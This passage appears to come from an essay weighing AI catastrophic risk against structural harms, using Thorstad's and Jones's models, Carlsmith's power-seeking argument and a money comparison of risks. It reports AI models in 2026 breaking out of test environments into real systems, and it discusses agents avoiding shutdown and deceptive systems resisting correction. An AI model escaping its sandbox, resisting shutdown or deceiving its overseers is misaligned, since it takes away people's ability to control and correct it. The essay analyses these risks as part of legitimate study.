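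### Thorstad's reply

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count as much as present people. He argues in *High risk, low reward* that preventing extinction may still be worth much less than longtermists think, especially if the risk is high.

Suppose each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same probability of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − *r*, through this one and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

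*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises to 1 − (1 − *f*)*r*, and the gain is

*v*[1 − (1 − *f*)*r*] ÷ *r* − *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* = *fv*

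Halving this century's risk *r* is worth half a century of human existence, whether *r* is 20% or 2%. Halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points, and if humanity survives this century it can expect five centuries in total, so the gain is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 centuries. Halving a 2% risk removes one percentage point, but survival brings an expected 50 centuries, so the gain is 0.01 × 50, again 0.5 centuries.

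Halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one, so it may be fairer to compare equal cuts in percentage points. This comparison makes the pessimist's case for reducing risk weaker, because removing one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* if the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* if it is 2%.

Thorstad also considers a future that keeps getting better, with the tenth century from now worth ten times as much as this one, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 50*v* when *r* is 0.2%, but only 0.5*v* when *r* is 20%.

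The value *fv* can still be large. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth ten years of everything good in the lives of everyone on Earth. But a tiny reduction in risk no longer automatically outweighs every other concern. A century with ten billion people contains a trillion years of life, so a donation that cuts the risk by one trillionth saves about one year of one person's life. Most donors could do more good than that by fighting poverty.

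### A time of perils

The result holds only if the risk never falls. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations might pass through a *time of perils*, when they have the technology to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. If humanity is in such a period and survives it, a long and much safer future could follow.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries, including this one, and the risk then falls from *r* to a much lower level, *q*. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by *f* is now worth

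*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed *v*. The rest is the value of the safe future, multiplied by how much the cut raises humanity's chance of reaching it. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut when the risk starts at 20% per century.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
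|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

If risk stayed constant, the same cut would be worth 0.1*v*, so a short dangerous period can multiply the cut's value by as much as 1,600. The length of the period matters because humanity must also survive the other dangerous centuries. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. It makes sense for the first person to do everything she can to survive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever he does, so it makes more sense for him to enjoy the time he has.

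Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Sagan hoped humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds no explanation of how greater wisdom would lower the risk enough. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but probably not against an AI system that could follow them there. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most pessimists blame new technology, which may keep producing threats.

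He leaves aside the most important possibility here, that AI itself will end the time of perils. If people kept control of a superintelligent system, it might help them prevent wars, pandemics and later AI disasters, leaving only one very dangerous transition to survive. But it might also invent new weapons as fast as new defences, and the risk would then stay high.

A longtermist doesn't have to be confident that the danger will pass. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table, and 90% to constant risk, should still value the cut at about 16*v*. But in that favourable case, humanity would survive for about a million years on average after the danger had passed. Thorstad has shown that much of the longtermist argument depends on a guess about the very distant future, though he has not refuted it.

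### Counting only people alive today

The case for reducing catastrophic risk doesn't have to rely on future people. American government agencies already put a value on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million and, on average, prevent one death. Economists call this sum the *value of a statistical life*. They estimate it by asking people what they would pay for safety, or by measuring how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

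Shulman and Thornley apply this method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, and his estimate for full-scale nuclear war, they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such an event in the next decade. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a set of precautions that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

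- at least five in nine people would die in a global catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points;
- across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation;
- at $7 million per life, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion;
- because the benefit may come only after ten years, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

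About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the precautions are worth their cost even if the government ignores future people and foreigners.

However, Shulman and Thornley set aside at most $10 billion of the money for AI safety and governance. Most of the total would go to preventing pandemics, for example through better protective equipment and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. Their calculation therefore supports preventing catastrophes in general more strongly than working on AI in particular. Still, on the same assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

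### How much to spend on AI risk alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same idea to AI alone. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output, mostly by limiting economic activity, in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least that large, spending a similar amount to reduce it may make sense.

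A value of $10 million per statistical life implies that people would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person. But that would be the right price only if the money removed the whole risk, so Jones also has to consider how well the spending works. In his model, people should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if they spent it on themselves. If *s* is the share of income they spend on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

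*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

*Effectiveness* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1%. He measures the value of life in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. This gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and *s* is also about 1.8% of income.

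This is a rough minimum, because effectiveness changes with the amount people spend. In the full model, Jones assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which could be removed by spending. He also assumes that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

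Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different ones. He varied the risk from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be avoided from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in 33.1% of them.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar does too little good. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

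ξ × *T* × *W* < 1

Here ξ is the fraction of the avoidable risk that spending a year's output would remove, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is what people would pay to remove all the avoidable risk, measured in years of income. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is clearly worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, *W* would be a tenth as large, the product would be 0.3, and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if spending were a fifth as effective, which would make the product 0.6. The model therefore strongly supports spending only if the money can effectively reduce the risk.

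Jones chose the ranges for his simulations, so the 33.1% depends on those choices and is not the probability that safety spending is useless. The 8.1% is the average of the best spending levels across many simulated scenarios, and the best level for a government that doesn't know which scenario it is in could be different.

In slides from August 2025, Jones recommends spending much less than his model implies. He says it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of American output, or about $100 billion a year. That is still 2,000 times what 80,000 Hours estimated was spent in 2020, so the fourth premise is probably true even if spending has grown enormously since.

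### How much risk faster growth is worth

The systems that could cause a catastrophe might also make people much richer and cure their diseases. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for those benefits. He supposed that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but also carries a one-time chance of killing everyone.

The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Jones measures this with γ, which is equivalent to η in the comparison between the worker's loss and the investor's gain. The table shows the largest risk worth taking, with and without the further benefit of AI cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

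| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is about 1, people keep gaining from extra income however rich they are, so they should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for fast growth. When γ is 2 or more, the benefit of extra income has a limit. Even unlimited income would justify an extinction risk of only 7.1% if γ is 2, or 2.6% if γ is 3, because people who are already comfortable have more to lose by dying than to gain by getting richer.

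Longer lives don't lose their value in this way. From one person's point of view, a lower chance of dying from cancer can make up for a higher chance of dying from AI. The researchers' median estimates of 5% and 10% are therefore too high to accept for growth alone if γ is 2 or 3, but low enough to accept if AI would also halve the death rate.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about the two wars will think the chance of extinction is worse and accept less risk. Jones also assumes a choice between taking the gamble now and never taking it. If a few years of safety research could greatly lower the risk, waiting might be better than either, although some people would die in the meantime of diseases that AI could have cured. Someone who would accept a 25% risk in return for a cure for cancer still has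 good reason to pay to reduce it to 20%.

### From more spending to a ranking

The four premises give a government strong reason to spend more on capability risks if it can find projects that work. They do not show the other part of the conclusion, that those projects do more good than every project on structural effects.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each dollar spent on AI safety brings $5 of benefits, while each dollar spent on helping displaced workers find jobs brings $8 for the first billion dollars and $2 after that. The government should spend the first billion on workers, then fund safety until the benefits of further safety spending fall below $2 per dollar, and only then spend more on workers. The safety programme easily passes a cost-benefit test, but it doesn't come first at every stage. Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, apply cost-benefit tests to spending on catastrophes,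 but they don't compare it with spending on wages, the environment or meaning. That comparison would need a common measure for very different harms.

Strong longtermism would put catastrophic risks first much more generally, because future lives could outweigh almost any present harm. But that depends on how much it matters if future people never exist and on whether the danger will pass soon, and both are disputed. Without those assumptions, a country that followed Jones's advice to spend $100 billion a year on AI safety would still have more than 99% of its income for everything else.

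## Whether a risk counts for less because it is speculative

Jones's calculations start from a 1% risk that nobody has measured, whereas a water utility can meter a data centre's water consumption. Many critics argue that this difference is reason enough to put structural effects first, because the harm AI does now is real and the catastrophe is speculative.

### What people mean by "speculative"

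The word can express at least four complaints about a risk:

- it is *improbable*, like a particular lottery ticket winning the jackpot;
- it has *no precedent*, so there are no past cases to count, as with the first Moon landing;
- it depends on a *long chain of assumptions*, like a start-up's forecast of its profits in ten years;
- nobody can *learn about it by trial and error*, because the first error could be the last, as with an all-out nuclear war.

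A risk can have one of these features without the others. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, but anyone can calculate its exact chance of winning. Nobody had landed on the Moon before July 1969, yet by then a landing was not improbable. Nuclear war requires no new invention, but nobody can run trial wars to see how one would go.

The complaint about trial and error also counts against the critics. People can wait for evidence when they can learn from their mistakes, but otherwise they have to act before they have it.

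The critics' argument relies mostly on the lack of precedent:

1. A harm deserves less weight if nobody can give it a probability based on evidence.
2. Nobody can do this for capability risks.
3. People can do it for structural effects.
4. So capability risks deserve less weight than structural effects.

Someone who simply thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely doesn't need this argument, because expected value already gives unlikely harms less weight.

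### AlgorithmWatch's objections

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how algorithms affect people, published a fuller version in 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp find three weaknesses in how longtermists and effective altruists reason about AI.

One is *technological determinism*, the assumption that technology will advance whatever anyone decides. Müller and Spielkamp quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said his company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities across most tasks. Once people take AGI for granted, they ask how to make it safe and stop asking whether anyone should build it. Müller and Spielkamp want governments to treat AGI as one possible outcome among others, which governments can promote or avoid.

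This is a fair criticism of Altman, but the argument for putting capability risks first assumes only that someone might build such systems. Many AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the most advanced work, so they evidently don't think AGI is inevitable.

Another weakness is false precision. A casino's figure for a roulette wheel is based on thousands of spins, whereas an expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% is giving a personal judgement. Müller and Spielkamp say that putting both numbers into the same formula hides our ignorance. The formula also multiplies even a 1% chance by countless future generations, so the result outweighs every present concern, including the human rights of people alive now.

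They suspect that this method favours risks with short causal chains, which are easier to model. They describe a neglected alternative, in which human rights violations could erode democracy until states can no longer cooperate to deal with threats to human survival. They say this route to collapse is about as plausible as AI that pursues the wrong goals. But it is also a long chain of assumptions with no measured probability, so by their own standard it too should count for less.

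The third weakness is an *illusion of neutrality*. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a calculation that puts it first looks impartial. Dignity and justice get little weight because they are hard to express in numbers, not because they matter less. This objection would stand even if everyone knew the risk was exactly 5%, because it concerns which values go into the calculation. It therefore doesn't support the claim that speculative harms count for less.

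Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and accept that future people matter. They would start from rights and from harm that investigators can document, while building "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". They reject letting extinction override everything else, which strong longtermism comes close to doing. But Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, can leave out future generations and still recommend spending large but limited sums on reducing catastrophic risk. The remaining objection to their arguments is that their probabilities are guesses.

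### Whether a guess is good enough

Müller and Spielkamp say that expected utility theory, the formal theory behind such calculations, "ideally works with objective probabilities". One standard version does not need them. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if she had assigned a probability to every possibility, even when there are no past cases to count. These probabilities express how strongly she believes things, and her beliefs can be consistent without being sensible. One person could consistently put the risk from AI at 50% and another at one in a million.

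It may still be wrong to treat a guessed probability like a measured one. In a 1961 thought experiment, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever colour wins, and many philosophers think this is reasonable.

If drawing a red ball means losing your house, though, disliking unknown odds gives you a reason to avoid the urn with unknown odds. So this attitude gives an unmeasured danger more weight. But it also counts against precautions whose effect is unknown. A minister who dislikes unknown odds might prefer a job programme with a proven record to a safety project that may achieve nothing, even if she worries more about AI catastrophe than about jobs.

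There is also a statistical reason for caution. Suppose ten projects would each do 100 units of good, but the estimates for them fall anywhere between 50 and 150. A donor who picks the project with the highest estimate will, on average, expect about 141 units and get 100. The rougher the estimates, the more she should discount the highest one, and estimates for AI safety projects are very rough. This gives the first premise some support, but only as a reason to discount impressive claims about what a project will achieve, not as evidence that the danger is small.

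Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to run a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was replying to the journal *Nature*, which had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI posed risks today.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that rubber seals could fail in the cold, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large trials to rely on either, so they used their judgement about a machine they knew well.

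Price adds that people should demand more evidence before risking the more harmful mistake. Emergency rooms admit many patients with healthy hearts to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack, and criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price thinks anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction must likewise be very sure.

The comparison with Challenger makes the case for fearing AI look stronger than it is. As Price says, the engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligent system. The emergency room can also tolerate false alarms because testing a heart is cheap, while halting AI development for years would be expensive. His principle justifies research and monitoring much more easily than it justifies a halt. It also doesn't give catastrophe priority over unemployment, and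 Price wants the same people to work on both.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Price's principle may also require us to take any fantasy seriously if its stakes are high enough. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a trillion trillion lives in return. You don't believe him, but if you give his story even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, maximizing expected value means handing over your wallet.

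Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. A fanatical theory holds that, for any guaranteed amount of good and any chance above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble on it is better than the guarantee. Expected value theory is fanatical if there is no limit to how much value an outcome can have. The table shows how many lives a gamble would have to save to match saving 1,000 people for certain.

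| Chance of success | Lives the gamble must save | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | a small city |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | about an eighth of the people alive |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 trillion | more than 100 times everyone alive |

The gamble can be worth taking for the sake of people who already exist if its chance of success is 1 in 100, but at 1 in a billion it can match the certain option only if we count vast numbers of people who don't exist yet. The odds also matter over repeated gambles: someone who took a 1-in-100 gamble every day for 80 years would win about 290 times, but at 1 in a billion she would have only about a 1 in 34,000 chance of ever winning.

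A decision should depend on how much the action changes the risk, which may be far less than the risk itself. If the risk is 1%, a national programme that removed a tenth of it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. A donor's $100,000 might have only a 1 in a billion chance. Even so, if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, the gift would save eight lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, without counting future people. A million such gifts, totalling $100 billion, would have the same effect as the national programme. Few people consider it fanatical to vote, although a single vote also has only a tiny chance of deciding an election.

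Fanaticism is a serious problem for Bostrom's calculation, in which a tiny change in risk outweighs nearly everything else because 10^16 future lives are at stake. It is much less of a problem for a government that faces a risk of about 1% and can substantially reduce it.

Avoiding fanaticism altogether is also harder than it looks. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023) imagine a series of trades that starts with a guarantee of saving 1,000 people. Each trade lowers the chance of success by a hundredth of its current value and multiplies the number of people saved by ten (these numbers are only for illustration). The first trade swaps the guarantee for a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people, which seems clearly better. Each later trade is similar, but after about 2,060 of them the chance of success is below 1 in a billion. Someone who prefers the original guarantee to that final gamble must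 either refuse, at some point, to accept a slightly lower chance of success in order to save ten times as many people, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, finds further problems with rejecting fanaticism. If there is a limit to how much value the world can have, and each additional life adds less as the total approaches it, then how much good a donor does today depends on how much value history already contains, including how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is easier to accept than the alternatives. Other philosophers see fanaticism as a reason to doubt expected value, at least for minute probabilities. A minister deciding how to respond to a 1% risk doesn't have to settle this, because 1% is not a minute probability.

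### Not knowing where an action leads

Someone who accepts that the stakes are large may still doubt that people can tell which actions make the distant future better. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are ignorant of nearly all the consequences of what they do. If a man helps an old woman across the road, he delays her, himself and then everyone they meet by a few seconds. If one of those people conceives a child that day, the delay can change which child is conceived. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a consequence of his help.

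The good and bad effects probably won't cancel out, as Greaves explains in *Cluelessness*. When many independent effects are equally likely to be good or bad, the size of their total tends to grow with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many effects make the total about ten times as large.

They do cancel in expectation, however. The man has no more reason to think that helping will lead to a future dictator than that walking past will, so the possibility gives him no reason to do either. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) adds the statistical reply that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the results of a single act.

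Greaves thinks the harder cases are those with specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. She calls this *complex cluelessness*. For example, a charity that gives out bednets saves children from malaria. It may also change the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem more widespread than she thinks.

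AI safety looks like a complex case. Research that makes AI systems follow instructions may lower the chance of losing control of them, but it also makes them more profitable, so companies may build dangerous ones sooner. Suppose a funder can conclude from the evidence only that a project's effect on the risk is somewhere between a reduction of three in a million and an increase of one in a million. Under a permissive rule, she may choose any option unless another is better on every estimate the evidence allows. Neither funding the project nor refusing it is better on every estimate, so she may do either. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that this conflicts with many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed.

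Uncertainty about the distant future doesn't favour structural effects over catastrophic risks. Generous support for displaced workers might keep a democracy stable, or it might remove the political pressure to slow AI down, and nobody knows which would matter more in a century. If a government can set such remote effects aside when it helps workers, it can also set them aside when it tries to prevent a catastrophe in the next ten years.

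Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, works out how long an improvement has to last for the longtermist argument to succeed. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, one is public health in poor countries, which produces 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is research to prevent pandemics, which slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney deliberately chooses a very low figure for this rise, 2 × 10^−14. If humanity then stays on Earth and enjoys 6 billion healthy years of life each year, the research gains, in expectation,

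6 billion × 2 × 10^−14 = 0.00012 healthy years of life per year

At that rate, the research takes about 83 million years to do as much good as public health. Something else might cancel the benefit before then, such as a later extinction, or a new intelligent species that would have replaced us anyway. The research does more good than public health only if such events happen less often than about once every 83 million years. If humanity settles other stars, there is far more value to protect, and the threshold becomes about once every 7,400 years.

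The answer depends strongly on the assumed effect of the money. Another estimate Tarsney mentions implies that $1 million could raise the chance of survival by 10^−7. The research would then gain 600 healthy years of life per year, so about 17 years beyond the next millennium would be enough. The two figures differ by a factor of five million, and nobody can measure which is closer to the truth. Tarsney concludes that the longtermist case is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

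### Whether AI systems would seek power

A capability risk can come much sooner than a thousand years from now, but the best-known argument for one is itself a long chain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set it out in six steps, all of which he expected to hold by 2070 with some probability:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that make and carry out plans.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
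3. It will be much harder to build ones with the right goals than ones that have the wrong goals but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of those with the wrong goals will seek power over people in ways that matter greatly.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

If each of the six steps has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 26% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the whole chain has less than a 2% chance. Carlsmith first put the chance of the whole chain at about 5% in 2021 and later raised this to more than 10%. Such a chain covers only one route to catastrophe, and a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen could cause one with hardly any of these steps.

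In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) attacks the reasoning behind steps 3 and 4. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same things, such as power, because they help with almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together: that power would help an AI system achieve its goals, that the system would therefore seek power, and that it would seek so much that humanity permanently lost control. Only the third implies catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

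A small fault in a system's goals is not enough to close this gap. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals but threaten no one. In Stuart Russell's more alarming example, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds. He argues that systems trained on so much human writing are unlikely to take an instruction so literally.

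Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to prove mathematically that agents would tend to seek power. In a simplified version of their argument, an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If someone assigns ten different values to these states at random, being switched off gets the highest value only one time in ten. So most possible sets of values would lead the agent to avoid it. Turner and colleagues suggested that such agents would also tend to gather resources at others' expense.

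Thorstad points out that avoiding being switched off is still far from disempowering humanity. He also shows that the count is easy to change. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a network of 90 harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland now holds 90 of the 99 states, so the same reasoning implies that the agent would go there about 91% of the time, and the danger would be easy to remove. If that seems absurd, the original count is doubtful too. There are many ways to harm an old woman and only one way to help her across the road, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. A person's behavior toward her depends on how that person's values formed, and an AI system's values depend on its training.

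This is a strong objection to inferring danger from a count of possible goals. It doesn't show that training will produce good values, and Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish the strong claim. He thinks governments' unusual level of concern requires a correspondingly strong argument. Price puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss the risk. Both can be right about different decisions. Spending 15.8% of national output, the optimal share in Jones's full model, would require a strong argument, while a much weaker one could justify paying for research.

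Suppose someone puts the total risk at 10%, with 9% from power-seeking AI and 1% from everything else. If Thorstad persuades her to cut the 9% to 0.9%, her total falls to 1.9%, which is still above the 1% that Jones assumes.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The second premise was easier to defend before AI systems began acting on their own. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey written against the sceptics, quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman comparing safety work on future AI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into real computer systems, so researchers had something like that future AI to examine.

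These break-ins support the early parts of Carlsmith's chain, because they show that companies build systems that can carry out plans and that some of those systems have gone beyond what people permitted. The break-ins also give Thorstad less reason to be reassured by GPT-4o, because a model that gives the right moral answer in conversation may still act differently when pursuing a goal.

The later steps remain inferences. A system might break out of a test only because that helps it finish its assigned task, which is very different from pursuing lasting control over people. These cases don't show that a system could keep such control against governments and armies, or that everyone would die if it did. Both companies could also pause some of their tests afterwards, so people were still able to stop these systems. The evidence makes some of the assumptions less speculative, but it doesn't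 provide a probability of extinction.

It is also relevant to whether people can learn by trial and error. Some sceptics expect AI to fail in small ways first, giving people time to correct it, and the break-ins are consistent with that. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that this may not happen. A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction would give no useful warning, so people can learn about careless systems from small failures more easily than they can learn about deceptive ones.

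### Forecasts about work and meaning

The third premise is true of some structural effects. Data centres' electricity use is metered, although AI's share of it is an estimate. Payroll records show that employment of young people has fallen in some occupations, although economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

But people compare AI's effect on work with a catastrophe because they fear mass unemployment and a widespread loss of purpose, which are forecasts rather than present effects. Most people would lose their livelihoods only if AI could do nearly everything they can do at a lower cost, new kinds of work did not appear, and governments did not share the gains. This is also a chain of assumptions without a precedent, since earlier waves of automation ended with more people in work. The evidence on lost meaning is even thinner, and comes mostly from short experiments and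 studies of unemployment today.

Critics argue that harms without evidence-based probabilities deserve less weight. Applied consistently, this argument favours measured harms, such as the strain on a town's water supply, over both extinction and mass unemployment. The measured harms so far are mostly modest on a world scale, so it would be hard to justify equal priority by them alone.

Mass unemployment is less speculative in one respect, because people can observe it as it develops. Employment figures come out every month, and a government that sees wages falling can respond before most of the damage is done. The forecast is therefore easier to check, but waiting to act is also less dangerous.

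The two fears also share an assumption. An economist who expects machines to do everything a worker can do has accepted much of the first step in Carlsmith's argument. She can't consistently dismiss that argument by calling such machines science fiction, though she can still reject its later steps.

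## Measuring unlike harms on one scale

Deaths, lost wages and tonnes of carbon dioxide come in different units, so people could agree on how likely AI was to kill people and how many jobs it would destroy, yet still disagree about which problem was bigger. Cost-benefit analysts usually convert all of these harms into money. Researchers who study happiness often use life satisfaction instead, and the choice of measure can change which problem counts as bigger.

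### What a common scale has to do

To combine harms with probabilities, analysts need a scale on which a loss of 100 is a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1, not just a ranking. Nearly everyone would rather lose a job than die, but they can't infer from that preference alone whether a 1% chance of dying is worse than certainly losing a job.

The scale also has to cover everything that matters, because anything it omits counts as zero. If a council chooses between two road routes by comparing only building costs, it treats traffic noise as harmless.

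### The comparison in money

No published study makes the comparison that follows, and its inputs are illustrative. On one side is a 1% risk that AI kills every American. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding it is worth $100,000 per person, which is where Jones starts too. On the other side, AI costs 17 million Americans their jobs, about one worker in ten. Each earned $60,000 a year and loses 1.4 years' pay over the next two decades, Davis and von Wachter's estimate for layoffs when unemployment is low. The cost of the layoffs follows in four steps:

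- each worker loses 1.4 × $60,000, or $84,000;
- together they lose about $1.43 trillion;
- spread over 340 million Americans, that is $4,200 per head;
- at $10 million per life, $4,200 is the price of avoiding a 0.042% risk of death.

The 1% risk of death therefore costs about 24 times as much as the layoffs. If the layoffs came in a recession and each worker lost 2.8 years' pay, the risk would still cost 12 times as much. With the smaller earnings loss, the two costs would be equal if the risk of death were about 1 in 2,400.

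The average doesn't show that 17 million people lose $84,000 each and everyone else loses nothing. Some philosophers object to adding up people's losses in this way, but cost-benefit analysis requires it.

The dollar value placed on a life is also uncertain. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists yearly values that rise from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. At the 2025 value, avoiding the 1% risk would be worth $142,000 per person. But these values come from choices about much smaller risks, and many households could not pay that much to avoid a 1% risk.

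Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI, but questions his valuing of extinction as the sum of individual deaths. To see whether governments behave as if they valued it that way, she looks at US spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,080 lives in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each.

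At that price, the 1% risk from AI would be worth only $7,500 per person, less than twice the cost of the layoffs. But low spending is weak evidence that people care little about extinction. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defence. She suggests people may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and countries may leave the spending to others because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Parfit would say Jones's figure is too low because it leaves out the generations who would never exist.

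### What a tonne of carbon dioxide costs

To add AI's emissions to the comparison, economists need the *social cost of carbon*, the money value of all the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does over time. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, put it at $185, with a range from $44 to $413. About $90 of that is for deaths from changes in temperature, $84 is for damage to farming, and the rest is for energy use and rising seas. A species that died out without affecting any of these would add nothing to the cost, so someone who values nature for its own sake will find the figure too low.

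Much of the damage comes far in the future, so the result depends heavily on the *discount rate*, the percentage by which a loss counts for less with each year of delay. Damage of $1,000 that occurs 100 years from now counts as $138 today at 2% a year, and as $52 at 3%. Rennert and colleagues prefer 2%. Their estimate falls to $80 a tonne at 3% and rises to $308 at 1.5%.

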